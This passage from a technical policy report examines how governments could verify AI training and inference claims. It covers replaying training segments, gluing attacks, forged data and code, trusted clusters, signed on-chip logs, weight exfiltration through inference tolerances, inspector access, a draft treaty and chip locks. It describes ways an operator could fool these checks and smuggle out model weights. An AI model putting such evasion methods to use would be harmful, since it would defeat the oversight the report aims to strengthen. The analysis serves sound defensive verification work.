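Repeating every run in full would be too expensive. Choi and colleagues calculate that a government would need to spend as much on computing for audits as every AI developer combined. If a share p of the segments is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false segment is

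1 − (1 − p)^k.

With 5% of segments false and 60 checks, this is 1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%.

The formula doesn't include segment length, so the verifier can repeat less computation by having the operator save checkpoints more often. If a run of 10^25 FLOP has 10,000 segments, each takes 10^21 FLOP, and repeating 60 of them takes 0.6% of the original computation. With 1,000 segments, repeating 60 would take 6%. But more checkpoints need more storage. At 2 bytes per parameter, 10,000 checkpoints of the example model would fill 20 petabytes, not counting the other values that training software needs to resume.

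Sixty checks are far too few when the false segments are rare:

| False segments out of 10,000 | Chance that 60 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95% | 60 |
| 100 | 45% | 300 |
| 10 | 6% | 2,600 |
| 1 | 0.6% | 9,500 |

These figures also hold only if re-execution always exposes a false segment. If it exposed one only half the time, 60 checks would have a 78% chance of catching an operator who falsified 5% of the log.

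An operator that used forbidden data only in a short final stage could fall in one of the lower rows, so the verifier should check the end of a run more heavily. The bottom row is what researchers call a gluing attack. The operator takes the first part of its log from an innocent run and the last part from the forbidden one, so only the segment where the two meet is false.

The verifier can run tests that need little computation on every segment. One checks for abrupt jumps in the parameters between checkpoints, which would probably appear where two separate runs were joined. Another relies on memorization. Choi and colleagues found that a model briefly memorizes the data it has just seen, so a checkpoint should do unusually well on the segment immediately before it. The verifier can test this on a small sample of the data. In their experiments, the effect was clearer in a model with 1 billion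 parameters than in one with 70 million. Their checks added as little as 1.3% to the computation of the original run.

The memorization test is good at detecting that the operator skipped declared data but much worse at detecting extra data, which matters for enforcing a ban on certain material. A model can memorize everything in the log and still have learned from something else. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) addresses this with a record of every update. After each update, the software condenses the parameters into a short fingerprint and adds it to a signed chain, where each record depends on the previous one. It also replays about 1% of updates, chosen at random. At that rate, an operator with 300 false updates has about a 95% chance of being caught, even if the run has millions of valid ones.

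In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the system almost always detected data that had been added, removed or substituted in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to corrupt a model. Training took at most 19% longer. The replays run on the trainer's own machines, so the method needs no trusted cluster, but it depends on the trainer being unable to alter or imitate a deliberately obscured program. Liu and Sharma built the system mainly for academic leaderboards, where that assumption may be good enough. It is much weaker against a company with Google's engineers and full control of the machine.

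### Small numerical differences

An honest replay may not give exactly the same parameters. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum rounds down. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds up to 101. Training repeats such additions trillions of times, and on GPUs their order can vary from run to run.

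Verifiers can allow for this with a tolerance. Choi and colleagues adopt a measure from earlier work:

error = distance between the replayed and declared checkpoints / average distance the parameters moved during the segment.

If the parameters moved 10 units in both versions and ended 0.1 units apart, the error is 1%. Re-executing one segment at a time keeps the differences from building up over the whole run. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients (the calculated directions of change) and sets its limit from the differences that honest runs produce.

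Any tolerance leaves some room for cheating, so exact replay would be better. TPUs have an advantage here. According to Baker and colleagues, Google DeepMind trained the first Gemini models on fully deterministic infrastructure, which builds on a long-standing property of TPUs. GPU software often doesn't fix the order of operations, because a variable order is faster.

Exact replay still takes care because the trusted cluster will usually have fewer chips than the original run used, and it has to add up partial results in the same order as the larger system. Hardware faults can also cause a mismatch. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found up to 30 memory errors per billion hours of device operation. At that rate, the 60,600 chips of the example site would have about one error a month. A single mismatch should therefore lead to more checks before any penalty.

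### Data and code made to pass the check

An operator might choose its inputs so that a false log replays correctly. It could start from parameters that look random but lie close to the model it wants to disguise. It could also construct training data that push the parameters in a chosen direction. Such data usually work only if the model trains on them when its parameters have particular values. If the operator has to commit to its data before anyone knows the seed that sets their order, shuffling should keep them from having the intended effect.

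Shuffling doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training data during training. Baker and colleagues think a verifier could instead check that the operator didn't generate the data in a way that makes forgery easier. One way would be to rerun the generation of a sample of answers and confirm that they came from the declared checkpoint.

The operator could also use code that appears to train a model but actually copies finished parameters the operator has hidden in the data. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring code with separate parts for running the model, calculating the gradient and updating the parameters. The verifier would connect the parts itself and prevent them from communicating in any other way. It could also replace the operator's gradient calculation with its own and check whether the results match.

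Useless calculations in the declared program are harder to find. If the operator declares operations it never ran, the log will seem to account for chip time that went to something else. Compilers and AI models that read code might spot the padding, but Baker and colleagues consider it the hardest form of inflated computation to counter.

Even a perfect replay only confirms which data the run used. Someone still has to decide whether the data are allowed, and an operator could disguise forbidden material, for instance by encoding biological sequences as something else. The verifier could compare the data's statistics with those of ordinary text, trace samples to their origin, or have an AI model read them. None of these defenses has been proven to stop every attack, and researchers have tested them only on small models. Choi and colleagues present theirs as an initial proposal.

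### The trusted cluster

Re-execution needs a modest amount of computing. Running at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second each, 1,000 chips could repeat 60 segments of the example run in about 42 hours, or 2,600 segments in about 75 days. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $30 million, and the verifier could use them for many runs.

Trust is the greater difficulty, because the operator must be sure that its models can't leave the cluster and the verifier must be sure that the results are genuine. Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues list it as still to be built.

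Cryptography could in principle replace the cluster. The operator can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove every step of a training run, using data and parameters the trainer has committed to. But these systems are too slow for now. Liu and Sharma cite one that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, and the example model is 100,000 times larger.

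A verifier of Google's fleet must again choose between Google's own TPUs, which could reproduce a TPU run exactly, and Nvidia GPUs, which round differently and so require a tolerance for small numerical differences. Cankaya and colleagues suggest either emulating the operator's hardware in software or using identical hardware without trusting it, with network taps to control what goes in and out. Emulation is so slow that it could cover only tiny samples.

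Combining two checks may work best. The verifier could replay whole segments on TPUs taken at random from systems that Google sells to other customers, and keep the declared result on a separate machine. A hidden function in the TPUs could then fake a match only if it produced the declared result without seeing it, or if the operator had hidden that result in the data. The verifier could also repeat small pieces of the calculation on GPUs or in an emulator to catch TPUs that compute incorrectly. Nobody has tested this combination.

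### From the trained model to the one in use

The verifier can run safety tests in the trusted cluster on the final checkpoint, whose hash it already has. It can also re-execute a sample of the answers users received to check whether the operator serves the same model.

*DiFR* (2025) describes how to check whether answers came from the declared model. The operator declares the model's parameters, number format, sampling settings and random seed. The verifier then recomputes a random sample of answers and tests whether rounding could explain any differences. If 5% of answers come from another model, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one, but the test must be sensitive enough to tell the two models apart.

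The tolerance matters because an operator could use it to smuggle out data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) tested recomputation on a separate, isolated server. This check limited hidden information to less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum for one model with 30 billion parameters. From that result, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could still escape. At that rate, a fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days.

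Exact replay would close most of this gap, and it is easier for inference than for training. Baker and colleagues found a fix for each of six obstacles to replay. The fixes include having the operator record its random seeds and which requests it processed together, because some models handle a request differently depending on the others in its group. Storing users' prompts and answers for later checks would add only about 0.01% to the cost of inference.

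### Signed logs from the chip

In the rival method, the chip itself produces part of the log. In Shavit's design, the chip's built-in software occasionally saves a snapshot of the parameters in its memory. Inspectors later examine a random sample of chips, and the operator has to match every snapshot to a declared training run. Baker and colleagues describe a broader version, in which protected system software signs a certificate for each job that states whether the job was training or inference and which model and data it used.

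| Task | Without an on-chip feature | With signed logs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the log in advance | The operator sends hashes as it trains | The chip also records snapshots that the operator can't choose |
| Confirming a training segment | Re-execution | Re-execution, or checks by protected software during the run |
| Ruling out undeclared runs | Sensors and compute accounting, with wide margins | A secure count of certificates, so that the operator can't drop one |
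| Confirming which model answered | Re-execution of a sample of answers | A signed statement with each answer |
| Judging whether the data are allowed | Inspection of the data | Inspection of the data |

The chip contributes most in the third row, where power readings are weakest. Shavit's method still needs the operator's training log and some re-execution, since a snapshot alone doesn't show which data produced it. Network taps could supply similar evidence from outside the chip if the verifier required the re-execution to reproduce values the taps had recorded.

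Signed logs also have to cover every chip in a run. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator could mix compliant chips with others that keep no log, so the compliant chips would have to check their neighbors' certificates. Ansari thinks the protected environments in current accelerators suit checks on a single GPU better than checks on a full frontier training run. Google doesn't yet offer the signed statements in the fourth row. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google's cloud service for Gemini doesn't give customers access to protected execution through the API. Even if Google added that access, the signatures would come from chips Google designed.

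## Access, secrecy and enforcement

A verifier can meter a rack, trace a cable or replay part of a training run only if the operator gives it access. Better evidence usually requires more access.

### What the operator has to allow

A site meter requires the least access. An electrician clamps it onto an incoming power cable and seals the enclosure. The verifier also needs the electrical drawings and at least one visit to check them, because Baker and colleagues warn that hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators could supply power the meter misses. Inspectors must then return to check the seal, since a tamper-evident enclosure is useful only if someone looks for signs of tampering. A tamper-proof enclosure would need fewer visits but is much harder to make.

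Installing sensors takes much more labor the closer they are to the chips. The 100 MW example site would need about 900 rack meters or 60,600 board probes. At two hours each, the rack meters would take 1,800 hours to install. At half an hour each, the probes would take 30,300 hours, or about 15 years for one technician. Switching every server off for four hours would lose 242,000 chip-hours, worth about $485,000 at $2 each, which is less than 2% of the $30 million assumed earlier for the probes.

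Maintenance is the longer-lasting burden. If Google's staff open 2% of the site's 7,600 servers each month, the verifier must inspect and reseal about five servers a day, which requires permanent staff on site. Clamp-on sensors may also be inadequate for measuring the power of individual chips precisely. Baker and colleagues expect that this may require extra circuitry between each chip and its power supply, which would mean altering the server's design.

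Checking chips against reference recordings of permitted work adds a calibration period. Kimpson used recordings from earlier days to fit the model and set the alarm threshold for a single GPU with 340 five-second windows, or about 28 minutes of recordings. If Google updated its serving software every two weeks and each new reference took three days to record, the verifier would spend more than a fifth of the year recording references. It would have to supervise the machines closely on those days, because any training included in a reference could keep the monitor from detecting training later.

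The operator will want safeguards against the inspectors too. In nuclear arms control, representatives of the inspected side accompany inspectors at all times. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors read the instruments' logs on site under the owner's supervision, as IAEA inspectors do, so that the instruments don't have to transmit anything. The owner could also examine a random sample of the instruments for hidden functions.

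### What on-chip features require instead

An on-chip meter moves much of this work from the data center to chip design and manufacturing. Google could add the meter to one TPU design, and every chip later made to that design would have it. Chips already in use would need to be replaced or retrofitted.

The verifier would have to confirm that the design does what Google claims and that the factory built that design. Baker and colleagues list the second task, comparing a scanned chip with its design files, as an open research problem. A 2026 survey of such checks by Ilhan and colleagues, cited by Cankaya and colleagues, concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. An attacker could alter the chemical treatment of a few transistors or substitute a piece of silicon inside the package, and nobody could repair the chip afterward.

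Existing security features have a mixed record. Baker and colleagues describe how a graduate student used a laptop to break an Intel security module in 2020, despite its high security certification. Intel also reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in the technologies that it and AMD use to protect computing and secure a chip's startup. Those companies were trying to keep attackers out, whereas a TPU's meter would have to resist tampering by the company that designed it.

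On-chip features don't remove the need for site access. The operator controls the chips' surroundings and could physically attack the chips, so Baker and colleagues suggest monitoring them with cameras. Scher and colleagues point out that owners of chips in unknown locations could decline a firmware update. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors visiting a data center would, in turn, probably need chips with activity logs to detect unauthorized training.

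### What the readings could reveal

Operators have good reason to worry that detailed measurements could reveal confidential information. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* cites experiments in which researchers recovered a model's architecture and hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training. One experiment used a GPU's magnetic emissions, and another used intercepted traffic between the chip and its memory. Network taps pose a greater risk to confidentiality because their samples can contain users' messages and parts of the model.

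Even a site meter can reveal something. Suppose a competitor obtains its readings, sees a training cadence of one second, and estimates that the run uses 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Each step then takes about 4 × 10^18 FLOP. At the usual six operations per parameter per token,

parameters × tokens per step = 4 × 10^18 / 6 ≈ 6.7 × 10^17.

If the competitor guesses that each step covers 4 million tokens, it would get a rough estimate of 170 billion parameters used for each token. The readings would also show when the run started and how long it lasted, which would be useful to a competitor planning its own product launch.

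### Protecting the secrets

| Safeguard | What the verifier receives | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute averages from a site meter | Average power | Kind and identity |
| Two site readings per second | A coarse power trace | Identity, and kind where the operator smooths its power |
| Analysis on secured machines | Results of agreed tests | Nothing in principle, but the machines have to be built |
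| A separate verdict for each site | Yes or no | Quantity and coverage when a run spans several sites |

Using slower meters is the simplest way to limit what monitoring reveals about the model. Kimpson and colleagues needed two readings a second to detect synchronized training in simulation, while the fastest board probe took ten million a second. The slow meter reveals far less about the model, but it can't show whether a particular board is running its declared job. Withholding the clock speed and refusing re-execution would also raise the upper bound on undeclared work from 34% to 116% of an A100's capacity.

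Secured machines let the verifier use detailed readings without removing them from the site. Baker and colleagues describe a trusted cluster in which the verifier supplies and secures the computers while the operator controls the room around them. The operator can block radio signals, watch what appears on the screens, and check that nobody leaves with an unapproved storage device. But the verifier can't take the data home to re-examine if someone later discovers a new way to disguise training.

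Hashes would help with this. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that would let the verifier keep hashes of network traffic. If the verifier kept hashes of the power readings in the same way, it could demand the original readings later, and the operator would have to store them for as long as the rules required. The proposed device also controls when it sends the hashes, so that their timing can't carry a hidden message to the verifier.

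The strictest safeguard is to release only a yes-or-no verdict. One verdict a day for each of 900 racks is 900 bits, whereas probes on every board would produce 2 petabytes of raw data a day. But a verifier free to choose its questions could still learn a lot, because forty yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any whole number up to a trillion, such as a model's exact parameter count.

The operator will therefore want to approve the tests in advance. Baker and colleagues note that an operator who knows the tests may be able to predict some of the results and check that nothing else leaves the cluster. But such an operator can also practice evading the tests. A reasonable compromise is to agree on the tests but let the verifier choose at random which chips or training segments to examine.

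Separate verdicts also fail when a firm splits a run between sites, because the run can exceed the threshold while each site stays below it. The secured machines would have to combine data from the whole fleet before a verdict is produced.

As a different kind of safeguard, Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centers apart from other data centers and sensitive military installations, so that inspectors see less that doesn't concern them. This would also make verification easier. Google would have to separate its AI work from the many other services that share its infrastructure.

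### Who can demand access

Governments can gather some evidence without the operator's permission. Wasil and colleagues list satellite images, whistleblowers, energy data, customs records and financial intelligence. These mostly help with capacity and coverage. Whistleblowers can also report what kind of work a company is doing, and Google's paper on the first Gemini models named 1,254 contributors who might have had something to report. To make reporting safer, Baker and colleagues suggest that companies regularly send employees to an office secured by the verifier, so that a visit doesn't identify someone as a whistleblower.

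A verifier needs consent or legal authority to install a meter inside a data center's fence. Executive Order 14409 relies on voluntary oversight, so it is poorly suited to compelling Google to accept one. But American law has precedents for permanent inspection of private businesses. Scher and colleagues point out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and that meat producers can't slaughter animals without federal inspectors on site. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a law in 1998 to apply it to private companies.

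An electric utility might install a fast meter to protect the grid, whether or not any government regulated AI. Choukse and colleagues gave an example of a limit on power swings that covers frequencies up to 20 Hz. To check directly for swings that fast, the utility would need more than 40 readings a second, far more than the training detector needs. An AI verifier would still need the right to see the readings, and a meter at the site's entrance would miss power swings that batteries had already smoothed.

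Google could also volunteer for monitoring. Because many of the methods are untested, Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programs, possibly through voluntary corporate commitments. A trial in one building would show how often seals break, how long calibration takes and how many false alarms occur, without exposing the rest of the fleet.

### The access terms in a draft treaty

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 goes much further. It would apply to any connected group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 that year. A pod of 32 sixth-generation TPUs would qualify. Private owners could keep their chips, but countries would have 120 days to move all such groups into declared facilities. Countries would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips and wait for approval. They would have to treat broken chips as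 working until the treaty's technical body certified their destruction.

Under the draft, declared facilities would have to accept continuous on-site verification. The technical body could choose from inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, on-chip features, declarations of workloads, and reruns of declared work. The draft therefore treats facility-level evidence and on-chip features as complements.

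Its terms on training are even stricter. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, a thousandth of the European Union's threshold, the developer would have to give supervised access to all its training code and data. Inspectors from the United States and China would be at the site, and both would have to approve the run in writing. Google's test of training a five-billion-parameter model across separate groups of machines used about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, so it would have needed this approval. Inspectors could not remove data or storage devices from the site.

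Scher and colleagues compare monitoring from the perimeter with inspections under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles. Inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving a former missile factory, but could not enter it. The researchers think similar monitoring of data centers would give useful clues, but that reasonable assurance would probably also require some mix of inspectors, cameras and on-chip features.

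Staffing such a system would be a large undertaking. Two resident inspectors at each of the estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW would make 670 to 2,650 people, before counting smaller sites. (Some of the larger sites do little or no AI work.)

The draft allows foreign inspectors less physical access to facilities that are sensitive for national security, in exchange for more automated monitoring. Governments would probably insist on something like this, but it could leave the verifier with the weakest evidence at the sites where a government most wants secrecy. Scher and colleagues concede that different treatment could damage the agreement if countries thought it unfair. They also say the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet.

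### Detecting a run and stopping it

A meter can detect training only after it has started, so whether the alarm comes early enough depends on how long the run takes. If the alarm comes on the first day and investigators need another two weeks to confirm the violation, a run of less than two weeks could finish before they confirm it.

| Hidden run | Time to finish | Share completed when investigators confirm it |
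|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP on 3,200 chips | 90 days | 17% |
| 10^25 FLOP on all 60,600 chips | 5 days | 100% |
| 10^26 FLOP on all 60,600 chips | 48 days | 31% |

Monitoring can therefore help prevent a long run, but it may be too late to stop a short one. It is also poorly suited to preventing the release of a forbidden model, because a release can take only moments.

Once investigators have confirmed a violation, someone still has to stop it. Cutting power to the whole site would end the first run in the table, but it would also stop 57,400 unrelated chips, some of which might be serving paying customers. A verifier that knew which racks held the run could cut power to only those. The run's 3,200 chips would fill about 48 racks, but an operator could spread them over all 900, which would probably slow the run.

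The draft treaty would require operators to switch off hardware whenever the technical body couldn't get sufficient assurance of compliance. That would be a drastic response to an alarm from a power meter. Kimpson and colleagues give a false-alarm rate of 0.1% for their day-long test. At that rate, a firm with 50 compliant sites, each tested daily, would have about 18 false alarms a year. If every alarm led to a shutdown, the firm would have to shut down a site each time.

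An agreement could instead require the operator to explain an alarm. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could presume a violation if a party refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear safeguards, and that an agreement could make the refusal itself a violation. The power reading then only has to justify a request for records, access to the racks or a rerun of the declared work, rather than prove that training took place.

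### Locks and who controls them

On-chip locks could take effect without waiting for an investigation. In one design that Baker and colleagues discuss, chips slow themselves down unless the verifier regularly sends a signed confirmation that they are complying. Unlike a site meter, this would work even in a hidden data center, because the chips there would soon become useless without new confirmations.

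Such a license applies to the whole chip, so its expiry affects every job running there. To refuse one job and allow others, the chip would have to check each job automatically before running it, which Baker and colleagues consider more ambitious. Each chip handles only a small part of a large training run, so to enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the chips would have to exchange trustworthy records of how much computation the whole run had used. A mistake in the check would block legitimate work immediately, whereas a false alarm from a meter leaves time to ask questions.

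The larger worry is that whoever controls the locks can stop other people's computing for reasons unrelated to the rule. The draft treaty would allow remote deactivation by an Executive Council initially made up of the United States and China. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This protects an operator more if the parties must agree to stop the chips than if they must agree to keep them running.

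The United States can protect Google by refusing to agree if disabling Google's chips requires the consent of both governments. But if the chips need a license signed by both to keep running, China can shut Google down by withholding its signature. The draft's Council decides by consensus, which resembles the first arrangement. Its rule for approving training runs resembles the second, since inspectors from either country can withhold approval.

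Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of their proposed treaty. They argue that uncontrolled development is more dangerous, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might leave one to ten people with unrivaled power. To limit abuse, they propose multilateral control, narrow authority and transparency. Their comparison is persuasive only to someone who thinks superintelligence is a serious possibility. It gives little reason to add a remote off switch to a domestic rule that only requires companies to report large runs.

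Baker and colleagues also describe a licensing scheme in which the verifier could see licenses being issued but couldn't block them. A small set of the operator's own chips would issue the licenses, and the verifier would monitor all communication with those chips. The operator would keep backup chips in secure locations, because sabotage of the licensing chips could otherwise halt its work. Google would be licensing itself, but it couldn't renew a license without the verifier knowing. The scheme still requires TPUs that really stop working without a license, and Google would design those TPUs.
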